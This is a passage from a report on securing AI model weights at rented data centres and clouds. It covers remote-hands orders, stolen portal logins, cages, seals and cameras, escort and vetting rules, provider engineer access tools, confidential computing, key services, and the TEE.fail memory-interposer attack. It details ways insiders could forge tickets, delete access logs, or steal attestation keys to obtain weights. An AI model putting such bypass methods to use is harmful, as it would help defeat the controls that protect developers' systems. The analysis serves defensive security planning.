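5. The technician opens the rack and replaces the card. Equinix's *Order Types* lists other jobs that customers can request, such as removing equipment, shipping it out of the building or connecting an Equinix-owned laptop to a machine. A corrupt technician could keep a drive, fit a card with altered firmware or use an infected laptop.

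6. The technician closes the rack and the ticket. The developer can order photographs and, at some sites, watch the work by video call. It can also order a log of who entered the cage. But the technician chooses what the camera shows, and Equinix produces the log.

On bare metal, the neocloud or its landlord handles all six steps, so the developer controls even less. Compensation does not make up for this lack of control. Equinix's terms for US federal customers, for example, limit its liability for a Smart Hands job to the fee for that job.

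### Stolen logins at GDS and ST Telemedia

Hackers can attack the portal remotely, and at least one group has. In February 2023, Bloomberg's *Hackers selling stolen data centre logins* reported the theft of email addresses and passwords for the customer-support websites of two large Asian colocation companies, GDS in Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) in Singapore. The data covered more than 3,000 people at GDS and its customers, and more than 1,000 from STT GDC. Amazon had 99 of the compromised accounts and Microsoft had 32.

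The security company Resecurity, which had infiltrated the group, found the data in September 2021 and warned both operators. In January 2023 the hackers could still log in to at least five customers' accounts. Both operators then forced customers to change their passwords, and the hackers offered the data for sale at $175,000. The hackers advertised that buyers could use it for "access of cabinets" and "remote hands orders".

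Resecurity's *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* shows that the hackers' interests closely matched the steps of a repair. They checked whether remote hands were available, took over a mailbox that staff used to register visitors, and copied a list of surveillance cameras. Bloomberg adds that they had logins for GDS's network of more than 30,000 cameras, most with passwords as simple as "admin". With this access, someone could have registered a visit and perhaps used the cameras to see when the hall was empty.

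Both operators denied that customers' equipment had been at risk. GDS confirmed that hackers had breached its support website in 2021, but said that requests "typically require offline follow up and confirmation" (Data Center Dynamics, *Customer data stolen from GDS and STT GDC*). STT GDC (2023) said that its portals had no connection to its data centre systems and that stolen logins did not affect physical security, but also that customers used the portals to book deliveries. Staff who act on a forged booking could let hardware into a building even if the portal has no link to the door locks.

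Neither Bloomberg nor Resecurity reported that the hackers entered a building or placed a remote-hands order, so GDS's offline checks may have worked. How well those checks would stop a determined thief depends on the information staff check against. Resecurity believed the stolen records included phone numbers and ID card references, which GDS probably used to verify customers.

A developer can make remote-hands orders much harder to forge by requiring two of its engineers to approve each job. The provider should also confirm the job with the developer's security desk, by calling a number that can't be changed through the portal. The developer also needs to protect old tickets. At Digital Realty, a US data centre company, software with a customer's access token can retrieve all of that customer's remote-hands tickets, which could show a thief where and when technicians open racks.

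### What cages, seals and cameras can stop

A cage keeps other tenants and passing technicians away from the racks, but the data center operator can usually still get in. Equinix customers can add their own locks and card readers, but these cannot open the door by themselves or override Equinix's system. Customers can instead have Equinix's devices removed and control the door themselves, although Equinix may still enter in an emergency. In a shared hall, customers must use the cabinet locks Equinix supplies.

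Cologix's house rules allow it to remove disconnected equipment from a customer's cage without notice. A failed server awaiting repair could count as disconnected while its drives still hold checkpoints. The developer should ask for an exception for anything that stores data.

Equinix can configure a cage door to open only when two authorised people present their credentials within a set time. This controls only entry, because one of them can then leave the other alone at the racks. A card reader inside the cage can record the departure, but a guard has to see the record and act quickly. Customers have to order both features specially.

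A tamper seal is a numbered sticker or tag that breaks when someone opens a server or rack. It can show a later inspector that someone has been inside, but it can't keep anyone out. A technician who opens a server for a legitimate repair has to fit a new seal, and one with spare seals can hide an unapproved opening of the server. The developer should therefore issue one seal per approved repair, record its number and have its own staff inspect a sample. Seals don't show whether someone has plugged a device into an outside port.

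Equinix's standard camera in a private cage points at the door, and customers can order others that cover rows or individual cabinets. Microsoft's *Datacenter physical access security* describes closer monitoring in the company's own buildings: cameras on the front and back of every rack, recordings kept for at least 90 days, and full-body metal detection on the way in and out. Screening people as they leave should make it harder to carry off a drive. Staff also check each incoming component against a ticket, according to Microsoft's *Datacenter asset management*, but a part with altered firmware could pass if it looked like the one ordered.

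### Why the developer needs its own records

Door logs and recordings are useful evidence against an outsider or a lone technician, who can't easily change them. They offer little protection against the provider, because the same company issues the badges, runs the readers and stores the footage. If an executive wanted to get a team into the cage, staff could:

- open the door with a key or override that the log does not record;
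- raise a false repair ticket, so that the log shows an ordinary visit;
- delete the entry afterwards.

If the provider sends each log entry to the developer immediately, it cannot hide a visit by deleting its own copy later. To detect visits that were never logged, the developer needs its own sensors, such as a camera facing the racks or a switch on each rack door, connected to a system that the provider cannot alter. It also needs permission to install them. Equinix reviews each request for customer-owned cameras and allows them to show only the customer's own space, while Cologix requires written approval from its local staff.

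A false ticket is harder to detect, because the visit would also look like a normal repair on the developer's camera. On bare metal, the neocloud writes the tickets, so matching visits to tickets doesn't help. The developer has to use its own monitoring to check that the machine was faulty before the visit.

The provider can still cut power to the developer's sensors and call it a fault. The developer would know only that it could not monitor the racks for a time. The safest response is to stop loading weights onto those machines until someone the developer trusts has inspected them.

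### Pairs, escorts and the staff they require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter rules for RAND's top security level. It is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from AI developers and data centre companies.

The draft sorts staff into five vetting tiers. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one tier below, needs an escort from the highest tier throughout the visit, and the site must log everything they do. Every entrance has a mantrap, a small lobby with interlocking doors that stops one person from following another in.

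Applicants for the top tier fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. Vetters interview them and their referees, then screen them again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and may need government help. A background check looks mainly at a person's past and may miss a bribe or threat that comes later. Working in pairs helps because an attacker then has to corrupt both people, or corrupt one who can act without the other noticing.

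The number of escorts needed depends on how often machines break. Guo and Tomlinson's worst case of one failure an hour would mean 24 repairs a day, and a very large cluster could need more. The table is based on illustrative assumptions that each visit takes 1.5 hours and occupies two top-tier staff, and that each of them works 220 shifts a year with six hours of visits per shift. The number of staff needed is visits per day × 1.5 × 2 × 365 ÷ (220 × 6).

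| Repair visits a day | Hours of top-tier staff time a day | Top-tier staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 72 | 20 |
| 48 | 144 | 40 |
| 96 | 288 | 80 |

On a looser reading of the draft, the second authorised person only has to be somewhere in the protected area, which could nearly halve the larger numbers. But even a site with few repairs needs about ten people to keep one pair on duty around the clock.

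Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At an assumed $250,000 each, 40 people would cost $10 million a year. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX that much about every two and a half hours from December. Finding and vetting the staff is harder than paying them, and each hire adds another person with unescorted access.

Doing several repairs in one visit would reduce the number of people needed. If a pair could supervise four repairs in three hours, 48 repairs a day would need 20 people instead of 40, but broken machines would stand idle for longer. The site could also vet its technicians to the top tier, so that a pair could do the repair without a third person to escort.

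If the provider of a rented site employs both members of a pair, its executives can pick two people who will follow orders. A developer worried about the provider itself should employ at least one member of each pair. In the middle row of the table, that means employing about 20 people at a site the developer does not run.

### The tenant in the next rack

Another tenant might be able to spy on the developer without opening its racks. Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company could spy on an American AI developer by renting space in the same building. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department.

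Colocation reportedly accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. American and Chinese companies are competing for scarce space in Southeast Asia, where a Chinese tenant would still be subject to China's intelligence laws. Colocation operators rarely tell tenants who else is on the floor. Short-term local contractors often do the constant work of swapping servers. A tenant or technician who visits regularly could therefore plant a surveillance device nearby or replace a part with an altered one.

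There is little evidence of physical tampering by other tenants. Shah and Feldman describe no case of one tenant tampering with another's rack. They mention a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024 because they feared surveillance, but that case did not involve two tenants sharing a building.

The evidence is stronger that spying from nearby is technically possible. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, concludes that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its electromagnetic or power emissions to extract secrets such as encryption keys, and that secret chip designs make this hard for independent researchers to study. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks for the most sensitive models to counter this threat. Neither source shows that a neighbour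 has stolen weights this way, although a victim might never notice a sensor that only records emissions.

Shah and Feldman's argument is stronger for technicians than for other tenants. A technician may have a work ticket to open the developer's cage, while a tenant would have to find a way in before replacing a part. But a tenant always has a reason to be in the hall and can fill its own rack with its own equipment. If that equipment includes a sensor, a wire cage does little to stop it from picking up emissions from the developer's hardware.

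The risk from other tenants also depends on the site. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, so its main concern there is the owner. Smaller sites that serve models abroad are more likely to have other tenants. A US rule of January 2025 would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman say the rule is effectively dead.

Developers are advised to at least find out who the other tenants are. For its most valuable weights, a developer can rent the whole data hall and check whose contractors service the power and cooling equipment inside it. If it has to share a hall, it can ask the operator to name the current tenants and to give notice before a new one moves in, early enough for the developer to move the weights elsewhere.

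## Controlling remote access by the provider's engineers

Renting a whole hall keeps other tenants away from the racks, but many of the provider's engineers never need to enter the hall. They can work on a customer's machines from another country. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* gives the usual reasons why Google's staff do so:

- a customer has asked for support;
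- engineers are debugging a fault or repairing corrupted data;
- an alert suggests that a service is failing;
- Google is investigating malware, fraud or other abuse;
- Google has to answer a legal demand.

Engineers can also affect a machine without opening any customer's files. They write the updates that the provider installs beneath the customer's software, and they run the control plane.

Cloud companies limit their engineers' remote access in two ways. Microsoft and Google let their engineers reach customer data, but customers can insist on approving each request and seeing a log. Amazon has tried to build servers that its engineers cannot log in to.

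### Approval and logging at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's approval tool for Azure is called Customer Lockbox, and the customer has to switch it on. Microsoft describes a typical request:

1. A customer opens a support ticket, and an engineer tries to solve the problem with standard tools.
2. If that fails, the engineer asks for temporary extra rights. An automated system checks the scope of the request and how the engineer logged in, and may also require a Microsoft manager's approval.
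3. If the work needs direct access to customer data, Lockbox emails the customer's approvers, who are usually the owners of the Azure account or its top administrators.
4. An approver reads the ticket and accepts or refuses. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.
5. If the approver accepts, the engineer has access for the period stated in the request.

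Lockbox does not require the customer's approval in an emergency, such as a major outage or an urgent security investigation. Microsoft says such emergencies are rare and mostly don't require access to customer data. Lockbox also doesn't cover legal demands or accidental exposure, as when an engineer records network traffic to trace a fault and the recording includes customer data.

Google's Access Transparency logs what its staff do with customer data, and Access Approval requires them to get the customer's approval first. Each log entry gives the reason for the access, the resource, and the engineer's employer, job type and country. Google also uses AI support agents, whose log entries give no country. An entry can show that an engineer had permission to read data without confirming that they read it.

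Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the cases that leave no log entry. These include access that the law forbids Google to disclose, and access by Google's standard automated systems, whose code several people must review before it goes into use. Access by staff the customer has given access to appears in a different log, if the customer has enabled it. The same exclusions apply to Access Approval. Google may also approve a request on the customer's behalf during an urgent outage, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*. Google logs these approvals, and turns them off for customers on certain products designed for European or national data rules.

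Both companies' tools should stop a lone engineer who has no good reason to open a customer's storage. They are much weaker against the provider itself, which decides what counts as an emergency, runs the software that enforces the customer's decision, and writes the log.

A developer can also undermine the tools by approving too much. An engineer with eight hours of access to weight storage would need to copy at only about 560 megabits per second to take two terabytes, which is slow for a data centre network. Approvals should be short and exclude weight storage wherever possible. The approvers' accounts need protection as well. An attacker exploiting the 2025 Entra ID flaw could have impersonated a customer's top administrator, who can approve Lockbox requests, but a Microsoft engineer would still have had to make the request.

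### The engineers in China and their digital escorts

Approval also fails if the person supervising the work doesn't understand it. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. These systems held some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

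The department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle such data. Officials had suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. Microsoft instead hired "digital escorts" through contractors. These were US citizens with security clearances, and they worked as follows:

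1. An engineer in China filed a ticket to take on a repair or update.
2. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call.
3. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands.
4. The escort pasted the commands into the government's system.

At one contractor, Insight Global, a team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. The company advertised the job with pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as desirable. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not notice a harmful script with an innocent name. He thought such a script could do only limited damage, and said the escort provided a recording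 and a witness.

US government guidelines for maintenance work already said that escorts should be technically qualified. Several people also warned Microsoft, including one of its cybersecurity strategists, who objected before the system began, and an escort who raised the problem repeatedly over several years. A former Insight Global contractor complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. The inspector general of the department's IT agency interviewed him, then closed the case and referred the matter to the agency's management.

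Microsoft defended the arrangement, saying that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that it had other checks, including automated code reviews and an internal approval process. ProPublica found no evidence that any of the engineers had attacked the government, but a successful attack might have looked like ordinary maintenance.

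Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts. But John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, had not known about them, and a spokesman for its IT agency at first could not find anyone who had. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department and found no mention of foreign engineers or operations in China.

Soon after the story became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported. Microsoft announced in July that it had stopped using engineers in China for the department's clouds. It would not say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them or whether it would keep using escorts. It confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community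 Cloud, a separate service for public bodies. Hegseth announced an audit in August.

In September 2025 the department changed its rules for cloud suppliers. According to ProPublica, the new rules ban suppliers from using staff based in China on the department's systems and require them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers. These rules are narrower than Hegseth's first statement, since the record-keeping requirement suggests that suppliers can still employ some foreign engineers.

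An AI developer has far more technical skill than the escorts had, but it faces a milder version of their problem, because the provider's engineers understand the failed storage system or network better than its own engineers do. Erickson said that often only the people who work on a cloud service know how to fix it. When a provider asks for access, the developer should therefore require a written explanation of each command and keep weights off the machine during the work. It should also ask where the engineers are and who employs them, because the Defense Department, which has far more bargaining power than most customers, apparently did not find out for years.

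### How Amazon's Nitro System removes the login

Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes the second approach with the Nitro System, the design behind its rented servers. AWS says that nobody, including its most senior administrators, can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of a customer's machine. Staff who need to maintain a server can only send it commands from a fixed list, such as to start or stop a machine, and none of them returns customer data.

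AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* divides the design into three parts:

- **Nitro Cards** are small separate computers inside the server. They handle all its connections to the network, to storage and to Amazon's control plane, and they encrypt stored data. The storage keys are readable only in the cards' own protected memory.
- **The Nitro Security Chip** sits on the main circuit board. It keeps the main processors switched off at startup until a Nitro Card has checked the firmware, and it prevents customers from altering that firmware.
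- **The Nitro Hypervisor** is the virtualisation layer. Amazon left out the network software, the general file system and the command line, so an engineer has nothing to log in to.

The parts also never initiate communication with the outside. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, they wait for a command, carry it out and return a result. If an intruder took over the hypervisor and tried to contact a Nitro Card, the card should reject the attempt and raise an alarm.

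In the digital escort system, the escort had a command line and could run whatever script the engineer sent. A Nitro server has no command line, so an escort's judgement would not matter. Nitro's design also has no emergency procedure for bypassing its protections, whereas Microsoft and Google both allow for one.

### What NCC Group examined

Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review these claims in late 2022. NCC's report, published in Spanish as *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), assessed seven of them. Four concern access: staff cannot log in to the server, use administrative commands to reach customer content, read encrypted storage, or read encrypted network traffic. Two more are that every administrative command requires authorisation and that every command is logged. The last is that servers run only tested and signed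 software, and no employee can install code on them directly.

NCC found no gaps in the design that would undermine any of the seven claims. It concluded that a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure. The operator could presumably interrupt a customer's work but could not read the customer's data. Staff permissions expire after a short time, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect.

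The reviewers interviewed Amazon's engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal documents on an Amazon system without taking copies. They did no hands-on testing. They said they could not vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told them, or for whether the servers Amazon had built matched the design. Their scope also excluded:

- the hypervisor, the firmware and the Nitro Cards themselves;
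- the wider control plane of Amazon's server rental service;
- buildings and physical security;
- an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

NCC's review did not assess physical attackers, whom it either left to other work or excluded. It is therefore not evidence that someone standing next to an Amazon server cannot get at its data, though people sometimes cite it that way. Nor does it settle Habryka's argument about a team that an executive sends into the data hall.

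Amazon has done some work of its own to check that the product matches the design. It says it has proved mathematically that the part of the Nitro Card that interprets commands from the network has no memory errors, a common kind of security flaw. A proof is stronger evidence than an interview, but this one covers a small part of the system.

The storage claim covers only a server's local disks and encrypted volumes on EBS, Amazon's network storage, and customers can still create unencrypted EBS volumes. None of the seven claims mentions S3, the Amazon service where customers often keep large files. A developer that stores checkpoints in S3 needs separate evidence about who can read them.

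### Updates that the customer cannot refuse

Amazon can replace the software on the Nitro Cards and the whole hypervisor while customers' machines are running, and customers barely notice. This helps Amazon fix flaws quickly, but a harmful update delivered the same way could remove the restrictions that keep Amazon's staff out.

One engineer would find it difficult to add harmful code alone. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, at least one other person reviews every change, and Amazon releases changes in stages. NCC's report adds that the design does not allow one customer's machine to be given its own version of the software. An attacker who wanted a particular developer's weights would therefore have to send the harmful code to many customers' servers, perhaps with a hidden instruction to act on only one of them, and more people would have a chance to find it.

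These checks do not help much if Amazon's leadership orders the change. NCC concluded that even a malicious Nitro developer could not introduce *unauthorised* functions, but executives can authorise a function, and they employ the reviewers. NCC also gave weight to Amazon's staff having no business reason to want customer data, but Habryka worries about a case in which someone senior has decided that there is such a reason.

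A signature on an update doesn't solve this problem either, because it shows only that the holder of Amazon's key approved the code, not what the code does. Someone could also steal the signing key, as Storm-0558 did with a key for Microsoft's logins.

Google's automated systems carry the same risk, because the people who review their code also answer to the company's executives.

Where engineers work still matters with Nitro, because Amazon says that globally distributed teams write the software. Their code goes through review before it reaches a server, which is much safer than an escort pasting commands during a call. But a developer worried about foreign governments should ask who can approve a Nitro change and from where. The developer can also use remote attestation, a signed proof from hardware of which software it is running, to withhold decryption keys from a machine whose software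 has changed unexpectedly.

### Coverage of AI chips and bare metal

Cloud companies designed most of these protections for general-purpose computing, so a developer has to check that they apply to the machines it is renting.

| Protection | Virtual machines with AI chips | Bare metal | Main routes left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Customer Lockbox | Virtual machines are on the supported list | No separate entry | Emergencies, accidental exposure, legal demands |
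| Google's Access Approval | Google's TPU service and its virtual machines are on the list | No separate entry | Automatic approval in outages, Google's automated code, secret legal demands |
| Amazon's Nitro System | Within Amazon's general claim | Yes, without the hypervisor | Amazon's updates, physical attack |

Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists limits for Vertex AI, a managed service for building and running models, but none for TPUs, virtual machines or file storage. Microsoft's list includes virtual machines, storage, Kubernetes and its OpenAI service. Neither list names bare metal, so a developer renting bare-metal servers from either company should ask for written confirmation that approval applies to those servers.

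Amazon's design works on bare metal because the Nitro Cards and the Security Chip remain in the server even without the hypervisor. It is less certain that the design protects data on AI chips. The hypervisor assigns these chips to virtual machines, and Amazon promises that no command exposes customer data on the server, which is broad enough to include weights in an AI chip's memory. But NCC's reviewers do not report examining servers with such chips.

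Large AI systems also differ from the servers of 2022. Rama (2024) reported that Amazon and NVIDIA were combining Nitro with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs in one rack, and that Amazon planned the same "end-to-end encrypted flow" for its second Trainium chip. A developer using either should ask whether the encryption covers traffic between the chips or only traffic that passes through a Nitro Card, and who can update the firmware on the chips and the switches that join them.

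None of the three products protects machines at a neocloud. On a neocloud's bare-metal servers, the developer can delete the provider's accounts from the operating system, but the provider's engineers can still load new firmware through the server's BMC. The developer should ask for the right to approve every BMC session and firmware update, much as CoreWeave's customers approve privileged access. SpaceX's engineers may have this kind of access at Colossus, and Anthropic has published nothing about who approves it there.

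## Keeping the weights unreadable to the operator

Approval rules and logs work only as long as the provider follows them. Confidential computing aims to remove that condition by using hardware that protects data while a program is working on it. Even the company running the machine should not be able to read the data.

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on a network, but a model can't run on weights encrypted this way because the arithmetic needs the actual numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere. Confidential computing confines the readable weights to a protected area of the machine called a trusted execution environment. The machine's own operating system can't read this area's memory, and debugging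 tools don't work inside it. The developer can use remote attestation to check which software is running there.

Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. Habryka cited its paper with Anthropic in the argument over ASL-3.

### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose a developer wants to serve a finished model on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs at a neocloud. The steps below combine the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic with NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

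1. **The developer encrypts the weights** and copies the encrypted file to the provider's storage. The provider could copy the file too, but could not use it without the key. The developer still has to trust every place that holds an unencrypted copy, including the cluster where it trained the model. A patient thief could also keep the encrypted file until someone leaks the key or breaks the encryption.

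2. **The processor sets up a protected virtual machine.** Recent Intel and AMD server processors encrypt this machine's memory and keep the provider's virtualisation layer out of it, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. During startup, the hardware records a fingerprint of the software that it loads. The developer has to trust the processor's maker, and also that nobody has tampered with the server.

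3. **The GPU signs a report on its own state.** NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each chip at the factory, where no software can read it. The developer has to trust NVIDIA and everyone who handled the chip on its way to the rack.

4. **A checking service compares both proofs with known good values.** NVIDIA runs one such service. Cohere, a developer that sells a protected model service, uses one run by Intel. The developer has to trust whoever runs the check, and it has to keep its own list of approved software up to date. If the list still includes an old version with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version and receive the key.

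5. **A key service releases the key.** The protected machine creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in its signed proof. The key service uses it to encrypt the key to the weights, so the provider's software can carry the reply without being able to read it. The developer has to trust everyone who can change the key service's rules.

6. **The protected machine decrypts the weights** and sends them over an encrypted link to the GPU. The developer now has to trust all the software in the protected area, since any of it could leak the weights. It also depends on the GPU's access controls. Jain and colleagues point out that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, because encrypting them there would slow every calculation too much.

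If all this works, a provider's engineer who controls the server, network and storage sees only encrypted data, but can still switch the machine off.

A fingerprint identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that everyone with something to protect be able to read the source code, build the software themselves and check that the result is identical. This matters most when the provider supplies the software in the protected area, as it might in a managed service.

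### Where to keep the key

The whole arrangement depends on who controls the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it.

| Location of the key service | Who could get the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's cloud, in the developer's account | The provider, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account | None at setup, since the provider supplies it |
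| A machine that the developer controls elsewhere | Anyone who can administer that machine | The developer has to build it securely and check the proofs correctly |
| Inside the protected area | Nobody outside, if the protection holds | Some systems have no safe place to keep the key when the machine restarts |

Using the provider's key service is convenient, but it does little to keep the weights unreadable to the provider, whose machines hold the key and enforce the developer's rules about who may use it. An attacker with administrator rights over the developer's account, which the Entra ID flaw could have provided on Azure, could also rewrite those rules and decrypt the weights.

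A developer gets more protection by running the key service itself, as long as it doesn't rent the machine from the company it is trying to keep out. A developer that uses several providers could keep the keys for one provider's sites on another's machines, and use a different key for each provider. A thief would then need help from inside both companies. Keeping the key inside the protected area is stricter, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report as effectively requiring it for SL4 and SL5.

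Wherever the key service runs, the developer should log each key release and match it to a planned startup. NVIDIA says attestation normally happens once, when a workload starts, so the key service doesn't have to be available all the time. For its riskiest models, the developer can keep the service disconnected until a machine needs to load the weights. This is less practical for a large fleet in which some machine restarts every hour.

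### Anthropic's loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small program called a loader, which the company was developing because some AI chips did not yet fully support confidential computing. The loader would run in its own virtual machine, and only it could decrypt the weights and pass them to the chip. The much larger software that handles users' requests would stay outside that virtual machine, so Anthropic could change it often without putting the weights at risk. The loader would run only programs that several engineers had reviewed and Anthropic's build system had signed.

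The design still depended on trusting the provider. Anthropic wrote that the features needed to share encrypted memory between a processor and an AI chip were not well established. Until they were, it would rely on its providers for physical security and the virtualisation layer. A dishonest provider controls both, so the June 2025 design would not have stopped the team Habryka imagined. Anthropic called the work early research and did not commit to a finished product.

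NVIDIA's protections apply only to its own GPUs, but much of the capacity Anthropic has contracted for is Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. A developer therefore needs separate evidence of the protections on each kind of chip, including whether the chip can sign a report on its own state.

NVIDIA has also proposed a design in which a developer keeps exclusive control of its weights, even on a customer's premises. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing private inference, which uses the same hardware mainly to protect users' requests. A system that encrypts requests can still leave the weights readable.

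### How much speed it costs

Encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU adds a delay. Jain and colleagues, citing two earlier studies, put it at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. One of those studies was on the H100, from NVIDIA's older Hopper generation. The published figures don't allow a clean comparison between one chip and many.

NVIDIA reports smaller losses on its newer B300 GPUs. It ran Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, with confidential computing on and then off. NVIDIA does not state how many GPUs it used, but at one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 400 gigabytes and one B300 holds 288, so it must have used at least two. The table shows the loss in tokens per second for some of the loads NVIDIA tested.

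| Requests at once | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA explains that starting each piece of work on the GPU adds overhead, which matters less when the pieces are larger. NVIDIA sells the chips and ran the test itself, with software changes intended to reduce the performance loss. The results are plausible for a well-tuned system, but a developer should measure the loss on its own system.

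Even a small loss of capacity is expensive at this scale. A developer that loses 7.5 per cent needs about 8.1 per cent more machines to do the same work, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.075) is about 1.081. If Anthropic used all the capacity it rents from SpaceX for serving and lost that much, replacing the lost capacity would cost about $250 million a month at December's prices. A loss of 1 per cent would cost about $31 million a month. A developer could reduce the cost by protecting only its most capable models.

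### Large training runs

In late 2026, a frontier training run is too large for any single protected group of GPUs. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 boards encrypt the links between up to eight GPUs. Jain and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in one rack, as the largest protected group. Traffic between racks travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet, which NVIDIA's encryption does not cover. A run on 100,000 GPUs would span about 1,400 racks, and one unprotected machine would break the guarantee for the whole run.

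Smaller training runs are possible. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a May 2025 Google announcement of protected cluster machines with H100 GPUs, for training as well as serving. A developer could also try to add its own encryption to the traffic between racks, but nobody appears to have published how much overhead that would add in a run with tens of thousands of GPUs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the design of protected training out of their paper. They suggest that a model dangerous enough to need SL4 or SL5 may need protection from the start of training, possibly even from its own developer. As a fallback, they describe securing the ordinary training servers as well as possible, encrypting the finished weights and immediately destroying the unencrypted copy. On a rented cluster, the provider could then access the weights for months before they are first encrypted. Confidential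 computing therefore currently protects the checkpoints of unreleased models least.

Serving is easier because each copy of a model runs on far fewer chips. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a two-terabyte model would fit on one protected board but leave little room for users' requests. The largest models may therefore need a protected rack.

### Cheap devices that defeat the hardware

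In October 2025, Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the newest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. It uses a device placed between a server's processor and memory to record the data passing between them. The parts cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025). The researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines. These sometimes included the keys that sign attestation proofs, taken from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

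A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one machine because its holder can sign a proof for a machine that has no protection, and the developer's key service would then send that machine the key to the weights. The researchers also used stolen keys to get around NVIDIA's GPU protection. They did not have to break the GPU, because Blackwell relies on the protected area of the host processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, as Thiergart and colleagues explain. In their draft standard, they call for chips that do both independently.

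WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks disclosed shortly before TEE.fail, also used an inserted device to capture data from memory. SecurityWeek reports that they worked only against DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works against DDR5, which newer servers use, so replacing old machines does not prevent this kind of attack.

AMD does not plan to fix the weakness described in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), which says physical attacks are outside the scope of the company's protection. Thiergart and colleagues find the same exclusion in commercial threat models for AI chips. A developer who thinks "the operator cannot read your data" covers a technician with a recording device is assuming more protection than the vendors promise.

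Someone still has to open the server and fit the device, so cages, tamper seals and working in pairs make the attack harder. The key service can also accept proofs only from a list of known machines, which stops a thief from using a key taken from another server. If a machine has been offline without explanation, the service can refuse it until it has been inspected. The list does little against the provider, which has the known machines in its own building. If the provider's executives order the attack, the developer has to rely on physical checks that the provider doesn't control.

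Some attacks need no physical access. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's protection, and a flaw Google found in 2025 that could let an attacker load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. Vendors can usually fix such flaws, so a developer should have its key service reject machines that lack the latest fixes.

Security specialists still rate confidential computing highly. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked it fourth in importance among priorities for AI security. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, which suggests they did not think current chips had solved the physical problem. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, though RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

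### The NEAR AI breach

A protected area is also only as safe as the software running inside it. NEAR AI serves open models on protected hardware and had told users that the design kept everyone out, including NEAR itself. In November 2026 an attacker ran code inside one of its servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program NEAR used to run its models.

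On 8 November the attacker could have read users' requests, including those in confidential mode, while the server was processing them. The attacker downloaded the account details of about 100 users and reached 18 AI agents on an older system outside the protected hardware. NEAR found no sign that anyone had opened stored private chats or uploaded files. It fixed SGLang on all its servers and replaced the credentials.

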